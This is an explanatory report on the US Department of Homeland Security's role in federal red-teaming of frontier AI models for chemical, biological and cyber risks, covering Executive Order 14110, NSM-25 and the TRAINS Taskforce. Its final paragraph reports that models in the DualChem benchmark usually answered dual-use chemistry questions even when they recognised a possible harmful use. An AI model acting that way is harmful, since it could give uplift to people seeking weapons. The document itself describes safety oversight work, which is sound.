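# The Department of Homeland Security, the TRAINS Taskforce and federal testing of AI models

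## What DHS was asked to do about AI before October 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a supporting role in federal testing of advanced AI models for national security risks. It was to supply knowledge of chemical and biological threats and of critical infrastructure, while other agencies led the testing. Its assignments are public in some detail, but there is little evidence of what it added to any test. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum that set out this role, and new orders gave DHS a different one.

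### The agencies and what each knows

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials want to know whether such a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. The usual way to find out is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm or fail. President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system."

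Judging a model's answers to dangerous questions takes a specialist who can tell, for example, whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work and whether the model has added anything to the information already available in libraries. In the US government, that knowledge is spread across several agencies, and some of it is secret.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops standards and test methods for industry. In February 2024, it launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do the same for AI models, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). NIST has expertise in measurement but no weapons program to draw on.

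The Department of Energy oversees national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The department can therefore run classified evaluations, which are tests that use secret threat or weapons information and so need secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, in April 2024. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. It later wrote that NNSA staff red-teamed its models for a year before the two sides began building safeguards together.

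Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as water systems and the power grid. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, who led CWMD in 2024, said on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that it trained and equipped five DHS components, including the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, as well as the local police who would probably be the first to encounter an attack. CWMD's work covered the period before an attack, and others were responsible for the response.

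CWMD has since closed. *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a May 2026 post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported that the department's spending bill for that fiscal year had moved the office's functions, money and staff to other parts of DHS.

### The tasks in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Most of the work it gave DHS on AI security is in section 4.

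| Provision | What DHS had to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1(a) | Coordinate with NIST, alongside Energy, on NIST's guidelines for safe AI, its benchmarks for harmful capabilities and its red-teaming procedures | 270 days |
| 4.3(a)(i) | Collect assessments of AI risk in each critical infrastructure sector, with CISA coordinating | 90 days, then yearly |
| 4.3(a)(iii) | Work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators | 180 days |
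| 4.3(a)(v) | Set up an advisory AI Safety and Security Board | None |
| 4.3(b) | Run a pilot that uses AI to find and fix flaws in government systems outside national security, then report on it | 180 days for the pilot, 270 for the report |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, in consultation with Energy and the White House science office, and report to the president | 180 days |
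| 4.4(b)(iv) | Design stress tests for the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, then report yearly | 180 days after the White House science office sets up a screening framework |

The weapons assessment brought DHS closest to testing frontier models. Biden told the secretary to consult experts "to evaluate AI model capabilities to present CBRN threats." But although DHS wrote the assessment of chemical and biological threats, section 4.1(b) required Energy to plan and develop the tools for checking whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. Commerce was to collect the results of companies' own red-teaming.

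### Infrastructure: guidelines, a pilot and weak risk assessments

CISA led the writing of the infrastructure guidelines, which DHS published on April 29, 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, they sort the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. They advise owners to build a culture of risk management, understand where they use AI, track the risks and act on them. These steps follow the four functions of NIST's framework: govern, map, measure and manage. The guidelines cover the use of AI in places like water plants and do not provide a method for testing a frontier model before release.

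CISA also ran the pilot on finding software flaws. Lisa Einstein, who led it, became the agency's first chief AI officer the same week the results went to the White House, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*. The order had not required CISA to create that post.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 sector risk assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had submitted them as required, but none measured the level of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The agencies had only 90 days. GAO also put part of the blame on DHS, whose instructions had not fully covered the steps of a proper assessment. DHS issued a better template in August 2024 and agreed to fix the remaining gaps. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an expected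 completion date of March 31, 2027.

### The CWMD report on AI and weapons

CWMD finished its report to the president in late April 2024. DHS at first released only a fact sheet. The full 24-page report came out on June 21 according to MeriTalk, or June 24 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

Callahan told the Washington AI Network that CWMD had talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. The office then shared its findings with other agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly." Georgia Tech, where Callahan spoke that September, listed the Department of Energy, the White House science office and third-party evaluators among the collaborators. Callahan described no experiment in which CWMD measured how much a model helped someone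 plan an attack, so the report's conclusions are better read as informed judgment than as test results.

The order covered all four kinds of weapon, but CWMD concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In FedScoop's interview, *DHS official*, Callahan gave two reasons. Chemical formulas and biological "recipes" are widely available on the open internet, where AI models can learn from them, while nuclear research is often kept on closed or classified networks. The Department of Energy was also already writing a separate, classified report on AI and nuclear threats.

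#### Present and future risk

Callahan said on the podcast that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), one reason the report gave was that some of the specialized chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates, produced made-up results and relied on doubtful data. The office expected accuracy to improve with further development.

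The worry was about future models. Callahan told FedScoop that people compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. A user would still have to turn a model's advice into a substance in a laboratory, and Callahan said the danger of AI helping with that step was perhaps three to five years away. CWMD called the boundary between the advice and the laboratory work the "digital-to-physical frontier."

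According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), CWMD warned that "cloud labs," which run experiments for remote customers, could let an attacker develop weapon components from a distance and perhaps anonymously. An attacker with access to such a lab would need less of the hands-on laboratory skill required to make these weapons.

Bloomberg Government called the report a "stark warning," but Callahan came away from the work less worried than before and said so in several interviews. The two views are compatible, since one is about where the technology was heading and the other is about how much time was left to prepare. The "not yet" assessment applied to the models of early 2024 and would become less reliable as models improved.

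#### Recommendations

Much of the report concerns agreement among agencies. CWMD found no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research, and it wanted regulators to reach a consensus on how to manage AI where it overlaps with chemistry and biology. It also wanted common rules on what to classify, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Common rules matter for testing because two agencies that disagree about whether a fact is secret will struggle to put it in a shared test.

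CWMD proposed criteria for keeping some scientific data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity or the ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers might use to train models. Callahan told FedScoop that content already on the internet would be very hard to protect. High-end subscription databases behind firewalls were the more practical target, because their owners could run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, before granting access.

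Callahan explained in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that the safe harbor proposal was meant to get people to report vulnerabilities. They might be lab workers or suppliers who notice something odd, or researchers who have accidentally created a new threat. The safe harbor would shield those who report from civil or criminal prosecution. Callahan conceded that this protection might need new regulation, which the office was otherwise trying to avoid.

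Several recommendations dealt with model testing itself:

- a standard framework for third parties to evaluate and red-team models before release, with reporting of hazards afterward
- sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"
- training on CBRN threats for evaluators and red teams who pass a background check or hold a clearance

The question sets are the closest thing in the report to an actual test, and FedScoop found it unclear what they would involve. The hard part of setting a threshold was deciding how much help is too much.

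#### Who would do the testing

Callahan wanted DHS to give developers guidelines, benchmarks and things to look for in their own red-teaming, rather than have the government red-team private companies' models. The leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but Callahan found that they were carrying out those commitments in very different ways. Some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary security teams, and some asked CWMD to look at their work.

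As a lawyer working on online advertising in the early 2000s, Callahan watched companies sign up to loose voluntary standards and then interpret them as they pleased, which ended in "a race to the bottom." On the Washington AI Network's podcast, the assistant secretary proposed common baselines as the remedy. But the example also counts against CWMD's baselines, because they would have been voluntary too, and Callahan said the advertising scheme had also lacked real enforcement.

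AISI was to be the main channel. Callahan said the institute had just hired people to work on chemical and biological threats, and suggested that federal specialists help it build unclassified tools from what they knew. The difficulty was telling developers what to look for without giving them "a specific recipe."

In his order, Biden had asked for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" risky models. Callahan proposed starting with existing laws, such as export controls and rules on foreign investment, and asking for new powers only if gaps appeared. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas took a similar position, arguing that regulation reacts too slowly to new threats. Nextgov pointed out that nothing in the report was enforceable. A DHS spokesperson said that CWMD would "explore how to operationalize" the recommendations through existing government groups.

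### AISI gets models to test

NIST met its own 270-day deadline on July 26, 2024. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, published by NIST, lists AISI's first draft guidelines on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful models, for example to develop biological weapons. These guidelines were also voluntary. The order had required NIST to coordinate this work with DHS, but the announcement does not mention DHS, so its contribution is unknown.

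On August 29, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it models to test, which guidelines alone could not do. Under each agreement, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and AISI planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

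Both agreements gave access to AISI. DHS was not a party to either, so its specialists would have to work through the institute or make their own arrangements. In October, Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that set out how the agencies were to divide the work.

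## What the October 2024 National Security Memorandum assigned to DHS

President Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on October 24, 2024. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and covers subjects from visas to power lines. Section 3.3 contains the rules for testing frontier models.

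The memorandum directed DHS to help plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks, advise the agencies involved in those tests, and continue CISA's work on critical infrastructure. It did not assign DHS any tests to run itself.

### Who was to test what

AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing for the whole government, before and after a model's release. The tests covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy," roughly what a model can do without a person directing it. AISI was also to be the main point of contact for developers. A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute.

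Biden gave AISI until April 22, 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release and to publish guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities and preventing misuse.

The memorandum assigned the classified tests to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, had until February 21, 2025, to develop rapid tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and it led the assessment of nuclear risk at every classification level.

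The Department of Energy received the most detailed instructions. It was to maintain facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, write automated tests, build an interface for human red-teamers, and work out how to move a company's model into those facilities quickly and legally. By April 22, it had to use these to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It was to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might make it more capable.

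Any agency that ran or paid for a safety test had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as classification rules allowed. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer. Companies would therefore deal mainly with one office, even if several agencies had examined their model. AISI also had to report its findings to the president by July 21, 2025, and at least once a year after that.

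### DHS's duties

The table lists DHS's duties under section 3.3, along with the Energy pilot project that DHS was to advise.

| Clause | Duty | Partners | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3(f)(iv) | CISA continues to apply AISI guidance to critical infrastructure | AISI | Ongoing |
| 3.3(g)(i)(A) | Write a roadmap for classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks | Energy and AISI, in consultation with Defense and others | 210 days: May 22, 2025 |
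| 3.3(g)(i)(B) | Advise on whether proposed tests are feasible, what results mean and how to reduce the risks | "Relevant agencies" | Ongoing |
| 3.3(g)(i)(C) | Energy's duty: set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | DHS as adviser, under the previous clause | 270 days: July 21, 2025 |
| 3.3(g)(ii) | Support the use of AI and powerful computers for biosecurity | Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, the National Science Foundation and others | 240 days: June 21, 2025 |
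| 3.3(h)(i) | Prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness | Defense, Commerce, Energy, the National Science Foundation and intelligence agencies | None |
| 3.3(h)(ii) | Prioritize research on AI security; CISA publishes guidance on known vulnerabilities | The same agencies for research; Defense, the FBI and NSA for guidance | None |

In the memorandum, Biden also told DHS to help intelligence officials find weak points in the AI supply chain by April 22, 2025, and to use its legal powers to help bring foreign AI experts to the United States.

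#### CISA and critical infrastructure

Biden told CISA to "continue" duties it already had. Some came from Executive Order 14110, and the others came from NSM-22, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), which Biden had signed that April. NSM-22 covers 16 sectors. DHS was the sole lead agency for eight of them, including dams, chemicals and information technology, and shared the lead for two more. Commerce was to lead the development of cybersecurity standards, while CISA gave owners and operators technical help and advice based on existing standards.

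AI guidance would follow the same path, from AISI through CISA to the people who run infrastructure. AISI was writing for developers, who need to know how to measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon. A water utility that buys an AI product doesn't need that measurement, so CISA would have to turn the guidance into advice the utility could use, such as questions to ask the vendor.

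In Executive Order 14110, the White House had also given officials 240 days from the completion of DHS's infrastructure guidelines to start work on making them mandatory, at least in part. Counting from the guidelines' publication, the deadline fell around Christmas 2024. Any such rules would have applied to infrastructure owners, not to the companies that develop frontier models.

#### The roadmap for classified tests

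DHS, Energy and AISI were to write the roadmap together and share it with the president's national security adviser. Biden did not require them to publish it. They had to consider four things:

- **The scope, scale and priority of the tests.** The agencies had to think about which threats and models to cover, how many tests to run, and which to run first.
- **Safeguards against misunderstanding.** The United States has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. If government scientists ask a model to help design a pathogen, even just to see whether it can, another country might take the exercise for weapons research.
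- **Protection of sensitive and classified information.** A good test question can reveal what the government knows about making a weapon, and so can the answer key.
- **Sustainable methods.** Developers keep releasing new models, so a test that takes a year of specialists' time is of little use.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) says the roadmap "will include" these four things, but Biden's memorandum says only that the roadmap "shall consider" them. The agencies could have met that requirement without settling any of the four.

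The roadmap was due 60 days before Energy's pilot project, so in principle it could shape the facilities. But 60 days is not much time to equip a secure laboratory or get security clearances for its staff, so Energy would probably have had to start before the roadmap was finished.

#### Advice on the tests

DHS's continuing duty to advise came closest to the testing itself, and it had three parts.

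DHS would help judge whether a test was feasible before it was run. Some test questions are useless because checking the answers would require dangerous laboratory work. Others would involve secret information that testers may not be allowed to give a company's model.

After a test, DHS would "interpret and contextualize" the results. A score of 80%, for example, means little unless the reader knows whether the questions covered the steps at which real weapons projects fail.

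DHS would then advise other agencies on how to reduce the risk, while AISI dealt with the developer.

Biden did not choose an office within DHS for this work, although elsewhere in the same section of the memorandum he named CISA, the Energy Department's NNSA and NSA's AI Security Center. CWMD was the obvious candidate, since it had just written the department's report on AI and chemical and biological weapons. DHS had no deadline for the advice and did not have to put any of it in writing, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the department gave it.

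#### Biosecurity tools, research and security guidance

The biosecurity clause covers five efforts:

- tools to screen biological and chemical research done on computers
- algorithms to screen orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids
- highly reliable software for new biotechnologies
- screening of orders and data from cloud labs and biofoundries, which are automated facilities for engineering organisms
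- ways to limit harm, such as vaccines and other medical countermeasures

DHS already had an interest in two of these. Executive Order 14110 had assigned it to stress-test nucleic acid screening, and CWMD had warned about cloud labs. Unlike model testing, such defenses can stop an attacker regardless of which model the attacker used, and they don't depend on a developer's cooperation. But the agencies were only to "support efforts" as appropriate, and Biden put no single agency in charge.

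The memorandum told DHS and seven other agencies to prioritize research on making AI safe, secure and reliable, but gave DHS no budget or topic of its own. It also told CISA to work with the Defense Department, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known weaknesses in AI systems and how to avoid, detect and fix them. The guidance had to cover vulnerabilities that AI might create in critical infrastructure.

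### A constructed example

The following case shows how the parts were meant to fit together. The company, the model and the timetable are fictional.

1. **Day 1.** A company gives AISI a new model that it plans to release on day 57. In AISI's unclassified test, the model diagnoses failed experiments on harmless microbes better than most trained biologists do. AISI suspects it could do the same for someone working with a dangerous pathogen, but staff cannot ask about that without using sensitive information.
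2. **Day 22.** AISI shares its concern with the company, the national security adviser and other agencies. Energy drafts a classified test. DHS specialists advise dropping a third of the questions, because nobody could check the answers without growing the pathogen.
3. **Day 30.** The company agrees to the second test. Energy's staff run the model in a secure facility and compare its answers with secret information about past weapons programs. They finish on day 40.
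4. **Interpretation.** The model has answered most questions correctly, which looks alarming. DHS finds nearly all of those answers in published papers. The exceptions concern one production step that has defeated earlier attackers, and DHS recommends blocking help with that step.
5. **Back to the developer.** Energy sends its results to AISI, which tells the company what kind of request to block without giving the secret reasons. The company can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing.

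The Department of Energy had some experience with the third step. Axios reported in November 2024 that its National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic would run through February 2025 and had moved on to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That work dealt with nuclear information, but biological tests would need different specialists and secret information.

A weakness of the timetable is that Energy could share its results as late as day 70, almost two weeks after the model's release, because it has 30 days to do so after finishing its test. Energy could report earlier, and AISI was supposed to give feedback on its own tests before release. But Biden set a time limit for completing classified nuclear tests and not for biological ones. He also did not specify whether DHS should interpret the results before or after Energy passed them on.

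### Was DHS "responsible" for chemical and biological threats?

A month after the signing, Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) summarized the agencies' roles for the legal site Lawfare in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*. They wrote that DHS, "in coordination with other relevant agencies, is responsible for chemical and biological threats." The preceding sentence covers NSA's cyber work and Energy's nuclear work, so a reader would naturally assume that DHS is a third testing agency.

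That is a misreading. AISI led the unclassified tests for chemical and biological risks. For the classified tests, DHS was to write a roadmap jointly with two other agencies and give continuing advice, while Energy was to supply the facilities and "expertise." Biden told NSA and Energy, but not DHS, to develop the capability to test models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security more accurately lists the shared roadmap, DHS's advice and Energy's pilot project as separate tasks.

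A summary by the law firm Covington makes a similar mistake, counting DHS among the agencies instructed to perform classified testing. This reading has some basis, since Section 3.3(c) assigns classified testing to the agencies "identified in subsection 3.3(f)," which include DHS. But DHS's only task in that subsection is CISA's work on applying AISI guidance, which is not a test and does not need to be classified.

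DHS did not present itself as the lead either. In Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Issues AI National Security Memo*, its spokesperson commented on best practices for AI in "the vital services Americans rely on everyday." The article's list of national security agencies that AISI was to work with more closely includes the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence community, but not DHS.

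The Department of Energy's position was not entirely clear either. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the signing, the department said it would "lead" on nuclear and radiological risk but "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical and biological assessments. "Coordinate" could mean taking charge of the other agencies or merely working with them. It seems no agency was clearly in charge of classified chemical and biological testing. The roadmap might have settled the matter, but leadership was not among its four required considerations.

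### What the memorandum left open

All of the testing, including the classified tests, was voluntary for developers. AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it a way to get access to the two models it was supposed to test, but other companies could refuse without penalty. A company could also accept AISI's test and turn down the Department of Energy's. Biden did not define what test results would count as dangerous, and AISI could only recommend changes to a developer.

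Funding was uncertain because Biden made the memorandum subject to the funds that Congress provided. On the day Biden signed it, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the administration wanted to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*.

The main reporting requirement also did not apply to DHS. It required seven other bodies, including Commerce, Energy and the US Agency for International Development, to send the president a detailed account of their work by July 21, 2025, and then every year for at least five years. DHS's chief AI officer belonged to a group that was to write a joint annual report, but that report was about how well agencies' own AI systems worked together.

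The R Street Institute's *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* notes that the White House released only the unclassified version of the memorandum. A classified annex covers further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and assigns agencies additional tasks. Some of those tasks may belong to DHS, so the table above may be incomplete.

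The timing was also a problem, because every deadline for building or running tests fell after January 20, 2025, when a new president would take office. Covington wrote after the November election that it was unclear whether Donald Trump would keep, replace or rescind the memorandum. Trump left it in force until June 2026, when he rescinded and replaced it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the meantime, the agencies could coordinate their testing through a new group, which Commerce announced four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum.

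## The TRAINS Taskforce and DHS's seat on it, November 2024 to May 2026

NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, shortly before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. DHS was a founding member and was still on the taskforce in March 2026. CISA explained what it planned to contribute, but NIST does not connect DHS with any particular test in its public accounts of the taskforce.

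### Members and tasks

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, AISI chaired the group. The other founding members came from four departments:

- Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency

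The Department of Energy's version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), names the ten laboratories. They include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that work on nuclear weapons design.

The members were to work together to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standardized tests for comparing models), assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. The work would cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, along with cybersecurity, infrastructure and conventional military power, and NIST left room for other subjects.

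The taskforce combined AISI's access to companies' models with the other members' specialists and secure facilities. NIST presented it as a way to implement NSM-25. NIST's announcement contains no budget, meeting schedule or procedure for settling disagreements, and it does not match agencies to risks.

Three weeks earlier, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, had been slightly more specific in the slides for *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024), which listed AISI's new tasks under NSM-25. These included coordinating with the NSA and Energy on planning cyber, nuclear and radiological tests, and with "other agencies" on classified CBRN testing. DHS was presumably one of those agencies, given its share in the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests.

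### What the members planned to contribute

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of ten Department of Energy laboratories on the taskforce, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said the taskforce gave AI safety experts a chance to evaluate models before deployment and find out whether people could use them for harm. Hodas wanted the results to show which safeguards a model might need. So at least one member laboratory expected to examine models itself as well as advise on other people's tests, although neither researcher named a specific risk or test.

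In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 blog post, CISA's deputy chief AI officer Jonathan Spring and strategic adviser Divjot Singh Bawa described the agency's plans. CISA would help build evaluation methods and benchmarks that fit with existing security testing, and supply expertise on cybersecurity testing. Its Vulnerability Management group, which already checked other organizations' systems for weaknesses, would do much of this work.

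In cybersecurity, CISA would overlap with the NSA. DHS's other likely contributions can only be inferred. Critical infrastructure is an obvious match, because CISA works with the people who run it. Chemical and biological security is another, given CWMD's 2024 report and the duties in NSM-25. But NIST's announcement does not mention CWMD, and other members also had relevant knowledge, since NIH and several of Energy's laboratories have biologists. Energy was the natural lead on nuclear risks and Defense on conventional weapons.

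### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

Most of Spring and Bawa's post is about testing methods. Software engineers have a long-established discipline of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does the job its users need. Spring and Bawa argued that red-teaming is one part of TEVV for AI, which should itself be part of TEVV for software. They said evaluators who ignored this would waste time reinventing methods that security specialists had developed over four decades, and organizations would end up running two testing processes where one would do.

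The post takes up three reasons people give for treating AI as a special case.

AI can endanger people, as can other software. In 1986, flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce and to trace to a particular line of code.

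**AI may fail in situations its developers did not foresee.** Automated braking software has the same problem. It must handle slick roads, unexpected pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely, and its designers must decide how large a safety margin they want.

**AI is unpredictable.** A tester may need many attempts to find a model's bad behavior, and a small change in wording can produce a completely different answer. Spring and Bawa replied that ordinary programs can be just as sensitive. In 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control by changing a byte or so of network input.

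The third reply is weaker than the other two. Spring and Bawa supported it with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, which they took to mean that nobody can prove anything interesting about a program in advance. The theorem means only that no single method can do this for every program. Engineers do prove that particular programs are free of particular errors, though nobody can yet do the same for the behavior of a large language model. Spring and Bawa also called ordinary software "fundamentally probabilistic" in the post, but the theorem does not make it so.

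Still, the argument works well for much of what CISA does. If a water utility connects a chatbot to its control system, an attacker who takes over the chatbot is a familiar kind of security problem. Spring and Bawa wrote that partners had already begun asking CISA to run penetration tests, or simulated break-ins, on large language models.

It works less well for chemical and biological weapons. A model that correctly explains how to make a nerve agent may have no bug at all, because the danger comes from the answer being accurate. Evaluators have to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. They need chemists and biologists for that, and a vulnerability scan won't help. "Fit for purpose" is also an awkward standard for a general-purpose model that a student and a terrorist can both use. Spring and Bawa accepted that AI testing needs "some adaptation,"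 but their examples come from software security and safety engineering. They make a good case for CISA's place on the taskforce but say little about how DHS would help with chemical and biological tests, where NSM-25 had given the department the most to do.

### The change of administration

The taskforce was two months old when Donald Trump returned to office. When it was founded, Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that Trump's plan to repeal Executive Order 14110 had put AISI's future in doubt. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that Trump could also rescind NSM-25 on his first day, but that national security policy tends to change less between administrations.

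Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that another order that month told officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced models. NSM-25 survived, even though Biden had issued it to fulfill a requirement of the revoked order. Just Security's 2025 podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* counted the memorandum among the Biden policies still in place.

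The revocation ended any DHS duties that rested on the executive order alone. DHS still legally had to deliver the roadmap for classified tests and the advice on them, because NSM-25 required both.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but the tasks in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) were mostly familiar. CAISI would remain the industry's main point of contact and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also develop evaluation methods and run tests with other agencies, including DHS, the Defense and Energy departments, the White House science office and the intelligence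 agencies.

Two things did change. Lutnick's examples left out civil rights risks, as well as system autonomy, which NSM-25 had listed with the other three risks. CAISI also gained a larger role in examining foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the result a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." That description fits the chemical, biological and cyber work, which is the part that involved DHS.

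CAISI chaired TRAINS but was not the government's lead on AI risk. In November 2025, a year after TRAINS was founded, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, urged the administration to give CAISI that role and enough money to carry it out. The report also called for a new working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Both offices are closer to the president than CAISI, which is a unit of NIST, and would more easily settle a dispute between departments such as DHS and Energy.

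### Growth and the May 2026 agreements

NIST's (2026) slides from a March 27, 2026 update to its advisory committee on its AI work list the taskforce's "current members" as CAISI, DHS (including CISA), Energy, Defense, the NSA and NIH, the same members as at its founding. But on May 4, NIST updated its original announcement to say that TRAINS had continued to expand and included participants from "more than 10 agencies."

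The taskforce may have grown quickly that spring, or the slides may have been out of date. NIST may also have counted members differently, since one department can contain several agencies. NIST did not name the new members, so the figure is little help in judging whether TRAINS had gained new expertise or more members working in the same fields as DHS.

The next day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, but CAISI had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

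NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* contains the most detailed public description of how TRAINS took part in testing. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions are useful because a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question shows only that its safeguards work, and evaluators also want to know what the model could do if someone got around them.

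NIST wrote that evaluators from across the government "may participate" in these tests and "regularly provide feedback" through TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. DHS specialists could therefore join a test or comment on it through the taskforce. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations had involved another agency, identify any agency that took part, or describe a classified test.

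### What became of the NSM-25 deadlines

Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, long after the deadlines for its main testing tasks had passed. The table compares four of those tasks with NIST's public accounts of its work in 2026.

| Task | Responsible | Due | Public trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models | AISI | April 22, 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, though NIST did not date them |
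| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, DHS and AISI | May 22, 2025 | No mention |
| Pilot project for running those tests | Energy, with DHS as adviser | July 21, 2025 | No mention; the May 2026 agreements support classified testing in general |
| First yearly report to the president | AISI | July 21, 2025 | No mention |

The roadmap was the only testing document that DHS had to help write, and it is unclear whether the agencies finished it. They had more than a year between its due date and the rescission. They did not have to publish it, so they could easily have completed it without the public knowing. Energy's pilot could also easily have run without public knowledge, because it would have operated in secure facilities.

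The closest thing to a public chemical test was DualChem, a benchmark the company Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale developed it with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 600 questions concern chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

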